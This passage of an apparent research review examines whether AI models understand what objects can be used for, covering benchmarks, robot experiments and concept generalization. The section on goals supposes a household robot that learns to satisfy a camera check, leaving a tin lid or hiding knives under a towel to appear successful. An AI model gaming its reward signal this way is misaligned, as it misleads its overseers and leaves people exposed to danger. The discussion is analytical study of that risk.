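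At each turn, the program that minimizes uncertainty asks the question that should narrow the candidates most, without knowing the answer. It solved 51.2% of the games, more than any model, and needed fewer than five questions on average. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore reflect a lack of skill at Twenty Questions. But unlike the models, the program could look up the properties of the typical objects in a table, and it never lost track of which objects still fitted. We can't tell how much of its success came from its questions and how much from the table. It also often settled on the wrong candidate, so narrowing the list is not enough to win.

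In some games, models had enough evidence to work out the answer but gave it late or guessed wrong. In one, the hidden object was a knife and the answer was "piercing". DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough evidence by its third question but used all 20 before giving the right answer. MiniMax-M2.5 had enough by its fifth question in the same game and still guessed wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then tried supplying the missing step. They had a language model use databases of everyday facts to write rules about which properties make an action possible. Under one rule, an object can pierce if it has a part that is pointed, rigid and thin. Adding the rules to the models' instructions raised the share of games that the smaller models solved by 4 to 15 percentage points, but lowered it for most of the stronger models.

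This difference arose because a third of the games had no rule for the right answer. When the right answer had a rule, every model improved, by 17.7 points on average. When it had none, the average score fell by 25 points, and the models that had been doing best lost the most. The rules made the models favour any candidate that had one. Such candidates made up about half of the list, and their share of the models' guesses rose from about 56% to about 85%.

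This preference explains part of the improvement but probably not all of it. In games where the right answer and five of the seven wrong ones all had rules, favouring candidates with rules would have helped very little, yet the open models still gained 11.8 points and the commercial models 7.5. The models were apparently better at applying a stated link between properties and a use than at supplying one themselves. Forbes and his colleagues had found in 2019 that BERT was weakest at relating properties to uses.

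Telling a model to reason about properties seems to help less than telling it which properties matter. In a preliminary experiment for *CreativityBench*, Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini 100 problems from the *MacGyver* collection. In one condition, they told it to list the tools, divide each into parts, infer the parts' physical properties and derive possible uses from them. Another model rated the solutions on a scale of 1 to 5. With these instructions, the average rating for feasibility rose only from 3.44 to 3.52, and the average for fit with the objects' physical properties rose from 3.44 to 3.54. In direct comparisons, the solutions were judged less creative.

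### Altered and invented objects

Recall and inference lead to different answers when a tool looks familiar but no longer works. One part of *PhysToolBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests this with pictures of broken tools, such as the cracked plunger, and models did far worse on it than people. The model can recognize the plunger, and it is allowed to answer "None" if nothing in the picture will do the job. Grok-4 scored highest of the large commercial models, at 52.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial associations between tools and tasks without really understanding how the tools work.

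Some of these failures probably happened because the models didn't look closely enough. In a follow-up, a program cut each object out of the picture and had the model examine it again before answering. GPT-5's score rose from 36.8% to 54.8%, and GPT-4o's from 35.5% to 45.8%. The closer look evidently helped both models recognize some of the faults, though GPT-5 still missed nearly half of them.

High scores on this test can mislead too. Prismatic-7B, a small vision-language model underlying the robot-control model OpenVLA, scored 56.0%, more than any large model in the main comparison. It did so only because it answered "None" to almost everything. Grok-4's relatively good result may partly have the same cause, since Grok-4 did much worse than GPT-5 on the easiest problems, where the right tool is always present and working. A fairer test would show each tool both whole and broken, and give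 credit only when the model gets both right.

*CreativityBench* could be used for a written test of this kind because it describes several versions of the same object in different conditions. For example, an empty vacuum cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion. A model that relied only on the object's name would suggest the same uses for both. However, the main scores combine all the versions, so they don't show whether models changed their answers when an object's condition changed.

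Other results from that test point towards association. When models chose the accepted object and part, a second model rated their proposed actions 3.59 out of 5 for feasibility, but only 3.20 for how well they relied on the part's actual properties. Models also often did better when the other objects in the scene had uses similar to the right one. If they were comparing the objects' properties, similar objects should have been harder to tell apart. Qian and colleagues suggest that models may have got clues from these objects about the kind of use required.

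Invented objects would avoid the problem of familiar names. Tür and colleagues have produced pictures of some by combining descriptions of outlines, materials and surfaces, such as a lopsided hourglass with one half caved in, or a jelly-like material that looks wet but is solid. Some of the objects have small holes that look like vents but do nothing. Researchers could ask a model which of these objects would hold water or bear a person's weight, and the answer would not have been in its training text. But Tür and colleagues asked only whether an altered object could keep its made-up name.

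The newest tests use familiar objects again. In *ToolDex* (2026), models see a real scene and list every tool that could do a job, such as stirring coffee. Many models suggested workable tools besides the one a person had used in the demonstration. That shows some flexibility, but the models could have recalled the alternatives, because people stir coffee with many things and write about it. Ma and colleagues tested newer models than Jiang and colleagues did, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on the conventional use of ordinary tools.

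The question in this section's title is still open for the latest models. Jiang and colleagues tested no version of Claude or Grok, no OpenAI model after GPT-5 and no Google model after Gemini 2.5. The broken-tool test included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-4, but its newest OpenAI and Google models were from the same generation as Jiang's, so neither test covered GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Older models' scores are a poor guide to how these would do, since GPT-4o was much better than GPT-3.5 at choosing substitutes such as the swimming cap.

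## Does learning from pictures or from action supply what text leaves out?

A written description contains only the properties its writer thought to mention. A photograph of the rubber boot at the campsite would also show how wide the boot is at the top and whether it has a hole near the toe. A photograph of a room shows which surfaces are flat, how high they are and what stands in the way. But no photograph shows how heavy the boot will feel when it is full of water, or whether a chair that looks sound will wobble. People learn this by lifting the boot and sitting on the chair.

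Pictures and action could therefore fill different gaps. When Gjerde and colleagues replaced objects' names with pictures, GPT-4o's score changed little, but the model presumably recognized most of the objects and could then rely on what it had read about them. Whole scenes are a harder test, because what a person can do in a place depends on its layout as well as the things in it.

### Eighteen models and forty photographs

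In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) showed 40 photographs of everyday places to 18 vision-language models and compared their answers with those of 2,043 people. The photographs came from the laboratory's unreleased collection, so the models can't have seen them in training. The models included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest.

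The 15 tasks fell into five groups. Some called for general knowledge, such as naming the type of place or listing the objects in it. Others were about what the place would sound and smell like, how safe it would feel, or how it would change over five minutes. Three were about affordances. People and models listed the things one might do in the scene, told a blind person how to walk through it, and described where they might sit down to rest.

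Many of these questions have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how much the models' answers resembled people's. A program turned each answer into a vector, and the distance between two answers was one minus the cosine of their vectors. The researchers then put these distances on a scale set by how much people differ from one another, which they call the human-calibrated cosine distance:

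$$\text{HCD} = \frac{d_{HM} - LB}{UB - LB}$$

Here $d_{HM}$ is the median distance between a model's answers and people's answers about the same photograph. The lower bound, $LB$, is the typical distance between one person's answer and the average of the other people's answers. The upper bound, $UB$, is the 95th percentile of the distances between people's answers about one photograph and the average answer about another.

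A score of 0 means the model's answers are as close to people's answers as those answers are to one another. A score of 1 means they are as far away as an answer about a very different photograph. Suppose people's answers about where to sit in a church typically lie 0.30 from the average, and the upper bound is 0.80. A model whose answers lie 0.45 from the average then scores (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30.

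The models' answers about affordances were further from people's than the average of the other four groups by 0.178, or about 18% of the distance between the bounds. When the models received the same instructions as people, their answers about sounds, smells and temperature were almost as far off. Prompts that the researchers had tuned brought those answers 0.27 closer to people's and answers about feelings 0.23 closer, but made no detectable difference to answers about affordances. Newer models also gave more human-like answers than older ones about the senses and feelings, but not detectably so about affordances.

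There may be an improvement for affordances that the comparison failed to detect. The estimated trend was towards improvement, at about half the rate for the senses, and its margin of error only just included zero. The comparison also used only three affordance tasks and none of the leading models of late 2026.

### Six explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested six possible reasons for the gap and easily rejected two. The prompts for the affordance tasks were not reliably longer than the others, so models that can take in only a little text had no special disadvantage. The models also did not use more hedging words, such as "maybe" and "seems", when they wrote about affordances.

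Alternatively, the models might know only stereotyped facts about what people do in kitchens or churches. The researchers reasoned that stereotyped answers would cluster around the average human answer more tightly than people's own answers do, and so score below 0. Only 13.8% of the affordance scores were below 0, compared with 37.4% for the senses and 54.7% for predictions about the future. This is evidence against stereotyped answers, but not against every kind of shallow association. A model that recommended any chair in view, including one behind a rope, would also be relying on association, but its answers would be further from people's. Some affordance answers were very far off, with 6.2% of scores above 1, compared with 1.2% for general knowledge.

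The models might also have failed to see the layout. To check this, one of the researchers wrote a description of each scene with distances and directions. The church, for example, had chairs immediately in front of the viewer and an altar about 25 metres away, up two shallow stairs. Six models then answered the questions about walking and sitting from these descriptions instead of the photographs. Their average score rose from 0.16 to 0.22, where a higher score means less human-like answers. The directions for walking hardly changed, and the answers about sitting got worse. When 800 other people worked from the same descriptions, they averaged 0.11 overall and only 0.04 on the sitting task. The models still did not answer as people did, even though the descriptions contained nearly everything a person needs to choose a seat.

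Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the part of the model that processes images is not the cause of the problem. Their result suggests that better vision alone would not close the gap on the sitting task. But it doesn't show that the models process images well, because a model could miss part of the layout and also misuse the part it detects. The gap also looks smaller in the figures than the main result suggests. With photographs, these six models scored 0.16 on the two tasks, not much worse than the people who had only read about the scene.

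Telling the models in the prompt that they were standing where the camera was, facing into the scene, improved their answers very slightly on average. Fewer scores exceeded 1, and answers about sitting improved more than directions for walking. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people automatically imagine themselves in a scene, with a body of a certain size, and that models do not.

The last explanation is that reporting bias affects captions too, since people who caption photographs seldom mention what a viewer could do there. The researchers searched two collections of about 12 million captioned images each, along with instructions from the how-to website WikiHow, for 40 words that people use to describe affordances and 40 equally common words for feelings. The words for feelings made up 52% of the matches in one caption collection and 56% in the other, but only 36% in WikiHow. The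 researchers consider the imbalance in the captions too small to explain the models' trouble.

Captions and WikiHow differed more in their grammar. Spatial phrases such as "path through the forest" were common in both, and slightly more common in captions. But sentences that addressed the reader as "you" were more common in WikiHow by over 90 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that models may lack examples that connect a place with somebody who will act in it.

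This difference is hard to interpret, because WikiHow consists of instructions and would address the reader whatever its subject. A caption such as "man resting on a low wall" shows that a person can sit on the wall without addressing anyone. Models also learn from far more text than captions, and much of it addresses the reader. A shortage in captions might explain why a model fails to connect a photographed ledge with sitting, but not why models also did poorly with written descriptions.

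### Human wording and correct answers

All these scores measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not whether the answers are correct. If a model correctly answers that a person could sit on a sturdy crate, its score drops if no participant mentioned the crate. A model that gives the usual answer scores well even if the chair in the photograph is broken. The sitting task also asked where one might *reasonably choose* to sit, so it measured custom as well as affordance.

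The length of the models' answers may add to the problem. They averaged 56.3 words, while people's answers averaged 14.4. Length alone can't explain why affordances came out worst, because the models wrote no more about affordances than about anything else. But extra words may do more harm there, since a longer list of places to sit will include places that people didn't name, while a longer description of a kitchen is still about the same kitchen. A better test would have judges rate whether each proposed seat or path would work, or would send somebody to the place to try it.

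The experiment is therefore good evidence that vision-language models describe affordances differently from people, but weaker evidence that they judge them badly. Rosenberg and colleagues note that future work could also look inside the models for knowledge of affordances that doesn't show in their answers.

### Features that depend on the viewer

An earlier experiment gives some support to the suspicion that models lack a viewpoint. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, borrowed a method from the research on people that Weiskopf reviews. A participant reads a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall", then sees a picture and says whether the sentence mentioned the pictured object. People answer about 47 milliseconds faster when the picture matches what the sentence implies, here a horizontal nail rather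 than a vertical one.

The researchers tested whether models also connect sentences with the matching pictures or sounds. Their main model was ImageBind, which learned from images paired with text, sounds and other data. They first checked whether its vector for a sentence was closer to its vector for the matching picture or sound than to its vector for the one that didn't match. They then split the task into two parts, using plain statements such as "the nail was horizontal". They tested whether ImageBind could match the original sentence to the right statement, and whether it could match the picture or sound to that statement.

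| Implied feature | Example | Sentence to picture or sound | Sentence to statement | Picture or sound to statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in its nest or in the sky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Coffee with or without milk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orientation | A nail going into a wall or a floor | No | No | Yes |
| Apparent size | A bottle in the fridge or at the end of the counter | No | No | No |
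| Loudness | A baby crying beside you or down the hall | No | No | No |

ImageBind could tell a horizontal nail from a vertical one, but it didn't infer the nail's direction from the sentence. It showed no sign of handling loudness or apparent size (how large a thing looks from a distance). Jones and colleagues point out that an object's shape and colour are fairly predictable wherever the observer stands, whereas its orientation, apparent size and loudness vary with the observer's position. That fits the idea that models learn what things look like but not how they stand in relation to someone. However, whether a person can sit on a box depends on its real height, which this experiment did not test.

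The experiment is also only weak evidence that ImageBind learned from pictures what it could not have learned from text. GPT-2, which learned from text alone, failed to match sentences with statements for any of the five features, including shape. But when the researchers compared the two models directly, the difference was not statistically reliable. ImageBind's sensitivity to shape was also slight. It helped predict how quickly people responded, but left most of the human effect unexplained.

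The way a model combines words and images may matter as much as how many images it is trained on. CLIP models process words and images separately and then compare the results. ViLT, which processes them together from the start, predicted people's response times for shape better than a CLIP model trained on about a hundred times as many captioned images. But BridgeTower, which also lets words and images influence each other, predicted those times worse than CLIP did. All these models are small and date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may well respond to features that these did not.

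### How reliably leading models see

Visual perception is still a weakness of leading models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

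Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once, so it is better evidence of where models fail than of how often. Only 16 of the questions cover everyday physical reasoning, so it is not a test of affordances. The exam is still relevant because a model that has learned what a hole does to a boot will give bad advice if it fails to detect the hole. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

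When models misjudge affordances in pictures, the main cause may be that they look at the wrong part of the object. To answer a question about opening a drawer, a model must find the relevant part and say what it does. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) separates these two steps and concludes that models mostly know what the parts do but attend to the wrong one. The effect appeared in every model tested, from three developers, and did not shrink in more capable models. If this is right, a separate program that locates the parts could remove much of the problem, but probably not all of it, because models in *CreativityBench* often chose the wrong part even when they had written descriptions of the parts and their properties.

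### Marking the usable part

Developers can also train a model to find the right part. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance-R1*, started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and gave it questions such as where to put one's hands to steady a cutting board while slicing mushrooms. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The model wrote eight answers to each question. A program gave each answer points for, among other things, marking a region that overlapped enough with the correct one, marking the right number of regions and naming the affordance. It then compared each answer's points, $r_i$, with those of the other answers:

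$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers earn two points each and the other four earn none, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. The good answers then get +1 and the bad ones −1, and training shifts the model towards the good ones.

The table shows the average overlap between the region a model marked and the correct region, as a percentage of the area the two cover together. The first set of images resembles the training data, and the other two come from older collections. Vision Reasoner is a similar model trained with reinforcement learning to locate objects in general.

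| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Vision Reasoner | Affordance-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonAff | 25.2 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| UMD | 33.2 | 44.0 | 49.9 |
| AGD20K | 20.3 | 27.0 | 31.8 |

Affordance-R1's improvement over Qwen2.5-VL-7B carried over to the older collections, though it was smaller there. But Vision Reasoner scored within six points of Affordance-R1 on every set, so much of the improvement could come from learning to locate things rather than learning about affordances. The training works by trial and error, but the model only tries out answers. It gets feedback on whether its mark matches the correct region, but never on what happens when an object is used, such as whether a board slips.

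Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, looked for affordances in the vectors of a CLIP model, which places pictures and captions in the same space. They took the vector for an affordance such as "movable", $\mathbf{z}_a$, and the vector for its opposite, $\mathbf{z}_{\bar a}$, and drew a line between them. Then they calculated where the vector for a picture, $\mathbf{z}$, falls along that line:

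$$\lambda = \frac{(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}_{\bar a})\cdot(\mathbf{z}_a - \mathbf{z}_{\bar a})}{\lVert \mathbf{z}_a - \mathbf{z}_{\bar a}\rVert^2}$$

Each picture gets a value for its position along a line from the opposite of "movable", at 0, to "movable", at 1. The program answers yes if the value is above one half. Fulda and colleagues had used a similar line, from *forest* to *tree*, to find things that a player can pick up.

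Before further training, CLIP was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. After training on a small set of labelled pictures, the method was right 94.2% of the time on the affordances it had learned, and 86.3% on pictures of kinds of object not in the training set. GPT-5.4 scored 78.9% and 79.4% on the same two tests.

One version of the method adjusted only the word vectors and left the picture vectors unchanged. It scored 96.2% with familiar kinds of object and 84.4% with new ones. CLIP's picture vectors must therefore have already contained most of the information, but it wasn't well connected to words such as "movable". This would make sense if captions rarely describe what a viewer could do with the things in a photograph. However, this version works much like a probe, so it doesn't show that CLIP itself uses the information.

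The method scored about 60% on affordances it had not learned, while GPT-5.4 scored between 82% and 85%. It had apparently learned some particular distinctions rather than a general way to judge what objects permit. However, 16 labelled examples of a new affordance were enough to raise its accuracy on that affordance above 92%. As with Affordance-R1, the correct answers were labels on pictures. Siva and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not adjust when a robot tries something and the result contradicts the prediction.

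### From a mark on a picture to a successful grasp

Methods that score well on labelled pictures can still fail often when a robot acts on their predictions. *Coupled Particle Filters for Robust Affordance Estimation* (2026) tested this by counting a trial as a success only if a robot could grasp the object at the predicted spot and move it. Two earlier methods each succeeded 40% of the time on cluttered tabletops, and 20% and 40% of the time on crowded shelves. The new method, which combines estimates of where an object can move and where a gripper can hold it, succeeded 80% of the time on tabletops and 60% on shelves. These figures come from only ten trials per method.

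Knowing where to act helps. In *O³Afford* (2025), a robot used a map of which parts of two objects go together, such as a hook and the thing to hang on it. The robot succeeded in about 80% of attempts at common tasks and about half of attempts at hanging. Without the map, it never hung anything. Hanging was also among the affordances that models rarely identified in Jiang and colleagues' game.

*GROW²* (2026) comes closest to the problem of the bucket and the boot, because its robot has to improvise a tool from everyday objects. A vision-language model chooses the object and the part to use, and other programs locate that part in three dimensions. The robot succeeded more often than robots using rival methods. The vision-language model had thus learned enough from text and pictures to choose some workable tools, but it needed help to locate the part precisely.

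### Learning from what objects do

None of these systems learned an affordance by acting. Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, tried an early version of learning from action in a simulated room. A program pushed or threw one object at a time from a set of 39, and a small neural network learned to predict where the object would go next. The researchers then used probes to test whether the network's activations distinguished objects that roll, slide, bounce, stack, hold things or fit in a hand.

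Probes could detect what objects can be used for from the network, and they did 4 to 11 percentage points better when it received the object's position in three dimensions than when it learned from video. They could even tell which objects can hold or support others, although nothing in the simulation had ever been stacked or filled. However, an untrained network with the same three-dimensional input also beat the video network on every affordance, which weakens the evidence that the trained network discovered a use nobody had shown it.

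This is probably because the input traced the corners of an imaginary box around the object, and their positions reveal the object's proportions and how it turns. When a ball rolls, the corners rise and fall while the centre stays level. A probe can learn a good deal from that without help from the network. Training the network often helped, but not for every affordance. Merullo and colleagues also chose the pushes at random, so the network learned from what happened to objects, without using them to pursue a goal.

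In *World Action Planner* (2026), a vision-language model plans a robot's movements with the help of a world model, a program that predicts what cameras would show after each possible movement. The developers trained the world model mostly in simulation, then on ten failed attempts by the real robot. On two new tasks, the vision-language model scored 10 on both when it planned alone, and 70 and 60 when it could check its plans against the world model's predictions. The world model correctly predicted how an object would clear an obstacle, although none of the ten attempts included that movement.

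This is good evidence that the results of actions contain something useful that the vision-language model had not learned from text and pictures. But they may have added precision more than knowledge of affordances. One task was to pick up a purple can and put it somewhere else. The model had surely already learned that a can affords picking up, but it had trouble with how far to move and when to let go.

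### Robots with unfamiliar objects

The newest robot models learn from recorded movements together with pictures and instructions, and produce movements directly. Many of them do well with familiar objects, but *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) warns that this doesn't show they can handle unfamiliar ones. Researchers have therefore begun replacing the familiar objects in tests with unfamiliar ones.

Small changes to the objects in a task often do little harm to a robot's performance. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot with extra training on movements learned to take a carrot out of a pot, and it succeeded 90% of the time when the carrot was replaced by an egg, a pepper or garlic. A similar robot without the extra training succeeded 73% of the time. In *τ* (2026), a robot with a sense of touch wiped a whiteboard successfully 95% of the time with a familiar eraser and 90% of the time with new ones.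 Plugging in a USB drive was harder because the plug has to meet its socket at exactly the right angle, while an eraser works almost however the robot holds it. Success fell from 40% with the familiar drive to an average of 30% with two new ones.

Practice can help with new objects too. In *VLaRL* (2026), a robot model learned in simulation to correct its own movements. Its success at pushing star-shaped and triangular blocks that it had not practised on rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 attempts. Its success at stacking cups in new colours rose from 22 to 25 out of 40, which could easily be chance. The largest of these efforts, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), used more than 100,000 hours of recorded movements. It did better than earlier models with unfamiliar kinds of object, but succeeded on only 57.4% of the tasks in RoboCasa365, a broad set of simulated household jobs.

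In almost all of these tests, a robot has to do a familiar thing to a new object rather than find a use that nobody has demonstrated. The tests also measure knowledge and skill together, so a robot may fail only because its gripper slipped. For the same reason, they can't show whether a model that has never acted could judge the affordance correctly.

Action supplies one kind of fact that pictures labelled by people cannot, namely what a particular body can do. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a person looking at a mug correctly judged that a hand could wrap around it. A robot gripper with a wide opening could do the same, but a narrower gripper of the same make could not. The person's label therefore held for only one of the two robots, just as Gibson's bench is a seat for an adult but not for a small child.

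## What this means for whether models extend goals and concepts as people intend

A robot's misunderstanding of what people want is harder to notice than a gripper too narrow for a mug, because the robot can still carry out the wrong task well. Suppose a family expecting a toddler to visit tells its household robot to put away everything sharp. The robot locks the knives and scissors in a drawer but leaves the jagged lid of an opened tin on the counter.

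An instruction or a set of training examples fits many concepts, and people usually settle on one by thinking about function and purpose. A model could settle on a different one. It would then behave as people intend in familiar cases but not in new ones.

### Which things count as sharp

The robot could go by what things are called, by whether they have a thin, hard edge or point, or by the purpose of keeping the child from getting cut.

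| Object | By name | By physical property | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carving knife | Put away | Put away | Put away |
| Scissors | Put away | Put away | Put away |
| Broken glass | Leave | Put away | Put away |
| Tin lid | Leave | Put away | Put away |
| Plastic toy knife | Put away | Leave | Leave |
| Bread knife that a parent is using | Put away | Put away | Wait |

All three rules give the same answer for the carving knife and the scissors, so a robot that has practised only on these could be following any of them. Purpose also affects what "put away" means, since a knife belongs in a drawer and broken glass in the bin. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a test of home safety inspection, gives kitchen knives on a TV stand as an example of a danger to children. A model could identify that danger from the word "knives" alone. But *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models,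 points out that homes also contain misplaced and fragile objects, and that people give ambiguous instructions there.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and no amount of pointing would settle which. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Concept Alignment* to argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. They also mention a program that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. That mistake is more like the robot's, because another example, such as a wolf on grass, would expose it.

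A mathematical account of how people choose among concepts shows why a few examples may not be enough. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, use a version of it in which smaller concepts get more credit for fitting the same examples. If a concept $h$ covers $|h|$ things, including all $n$ examples in a set $X$, and the examples are a random sample of those things, then

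$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(h)\cdot\frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

Here $P(h)$ is how plausible the concept was before the examples. Suppose the house contains 20 sharp things, 10 of which are cutting tools, and the family shows the robot a knife, a pair of scissors and a peeler. The last factor is 1/1,000 for "cutting tools" and 1/8,000 for "sharp things". If both concepts were equally plausible beforehand, "cutting tools" is now eight times as probable, because three tools in a row would be a coincidence if the family meant everything sharp.

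Knowing about the toddler can reverse this. If it makes "sharp things" 20 times as plausible at the start, that concept ends up 2.5 times as probable as "cutting tools". A tin lid among the examples would rule out "cutting tools".

Models and people can draw different conclusions from the same examples. Bazigaran and Sohn compared the two in a game where the player sees one or more numbers and judges which others belong with them. After seeing a single number, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that fitted a rule, such as multiples of 5. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen, though it generalized more when given more examples. This is weak evidence about how a current model would extend "sharp", because o1-mini is now old and the game used numbers rather than objects with uses.

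People also change which features they use to suit the task. *LECAT* (2026), a paper on how language models learn categories, gives the example of a lime, which people recognize by its shape and colour in a shop but by its sourness in a dessert. However, people don't always go by purpose alone. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments on a rule about shoes that seems meant to keep a floor clean. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, and people give weight to both when they judge such cases. Many preschool children also extend an object's name to other things of the same shape, even when they know what the object does. So people only tend to choose concepts by purpose, and a family's instruction may be unclear even to another adult.

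The last step has a mathematical basis. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls training ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. It proves that such training can produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. Any claim about what a household robot trained on knives and scissors would do with a tin lid is still conjecture.

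### Three reasons to leave the lid on the counter

The robot may lack the concept of sharpness, having learned which things people call sharp but not that anything with a thin, hard edge can cut.

A robot may have the concept of sharpness but not use it to interpret an instruction. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether a tin lid could cut a child, but take "everything sharp" in an instruction to mean only the knives and scissors.

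A model may also interpret the instruction correctly but pursue something else. If its training rewarded it whenever a camera detected no knives or scissors, it may have learned to pursue that result instead. It could then recognize that the family wants the lid gone and still leave it there.

Affordance tests mainly measure whether a model has the relevant concept. *AFFORDANCE20Q*, for example, tests whether a model can infer from an object's properties that the object can pierce things. Such tests reveal little about how a model interprets requests, because the job is usually stated and the model only has to say what would do that job. They reveal almost nothing about the model's goals, because nothing in the test rewards it for acting against its own answer.

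Better knowledge can even make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world but has learned a biased idea of what is good. Improving that model would make the agent less clumsy, but also better at achieving the wrong thing. For example, a robot that aims to look successful on camera might use its knowledge that a tea towel can hide things to cover the knives.

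### Fitting a model's similarities to people's

If a model groups objects differently from people, one remedy is to train it on people's groupings. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as background colour and texture.

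In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a small addition to an existing vision model on people's odd-one-out choices, producing a "teacher" model that imitated them. People had made millions of these choices, but about only a few thousand pictures, which is too little variety for retraining large models directly. The researchers therefore used the teacher to produce millions of artificial choices about a million other pictures, and trained several "student" models on those.

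The table shows how often models agreed with the majority of people on a new set of odd-one-out problems. It gives the lowest and highest original scores, and the best score after training. Random guessing would score about 33%. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of problem | Original models | Best after training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
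| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 63% | 66% |
| Boundary between categories | 70–94% | 93% | 89% |

The original models were often good at telling categories apart, but poor at relating categories that look different. For example, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits, but moved them closer to other animals after the training. The training also improved models' performance in 32 of 40 comparisons where they had to learn categories from one labelled picture per category. It raised their accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of pictures that often mislead vision models.

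This is good evidence that people's judgments can improve how a model extends a category. It is weaker evidence about concepts such as "sharp", because people chose the odd one out without a goal in mind. They would probably group a knife with a spoon rather than a tin lid. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context in similarity judgments. Training on such choices could therefore strengthen the grouping that leads the robot to overlook the lid, though nobody seems to have tested this.

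### Whether language already supplies the concepts

Even if all this is true of vision models, missing concepts may not be the main problem. If writing conveys people's knowledge of objects as well as Landauer thought, lack of grounding is not what limits models, and researchers should worry more about how models use their concepts.

There is good evidence for this. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that a language model's concepts cluster into categories such as animals and food, with natural things separate from man-made ones. The representations also predicted how people rate things on particular features, across 52 category-feature pairs. A model with such representations should be able to regroup things when the context changes, as the robot must do with the lid.

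Concepts learned from text can also carry over to pictures. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected a language model to a vision model that had never been trained with text, and trained only the link between them. The combined system learned to answer questions such as whether a picture contained a parrot, but no training picture had the label "bird" or "animal". It still identified birds and animals in new pictures more often than chance. Since the vision model had learned no words, the knowledge that parrots are birds must have come from the language model.

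The same experiment suggests that language helps a model recognize a category in pictures only if its members look somewhat alike. When Xu and colleagues scrambled the training so that, for example, pictures of hummus counted as one kind of bird and pictures of bandages as another, the system did no better than chance on the wider category. It still succeeded when they swapped pictures only within a category, so that one kind of bird stood in for another. Knives, broken glass and tin lids look less alike than birds do, so language might help less with "sharp things". This is a conjecture, because Xu and colleagues did not test categories based on what objects can do, and their language models were small.

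Language models probably do learn what common objects can do, not only which words occur together. A leading model would very likely answer that a tin's lid can cut a child. But it can't learn from text whether a particular lid has the smooth edge that some tin openers leave. It would have to see or feel the lid. And even a model with the right concept may fail to apply it.

### From knowing a danger to acting on it

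*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests whether models that control robots deal safely with household dangers. It covers 12 vision-language models and eight models that produce a robot's movements directly, across 91 hazardous scenes. In one example, GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, recognized a household risk but did not behave safely when it controlled the robot. This shows that recognizing a danger doesn't guarantee safe action, although one example can't show how common the problem is. The test also measures whether each robot can complete safe tasks, because otherwise a robot that refused everything or could do nothing would look careful.

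Models seem to interpret written rules more like people do. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* reports that earlier experiments found very high correlations between people's and language models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule. But a model's answers varied less than people's, so it could match people's average judgment without reflecting how much they disagree.

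Models also disagree with one another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models apply 56 rules for AI behaviour, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Most models tended to read the rules broadly, and they reached different judgments on many of them. On five rules studied more closely, the models generally disagreed most when they had no instructions on how to interpret the rules. These results suggest that a family could make a robot's behaviour more predictable by explaining why they want the sharp things gone, though the experiment tested written rules, not household objects.

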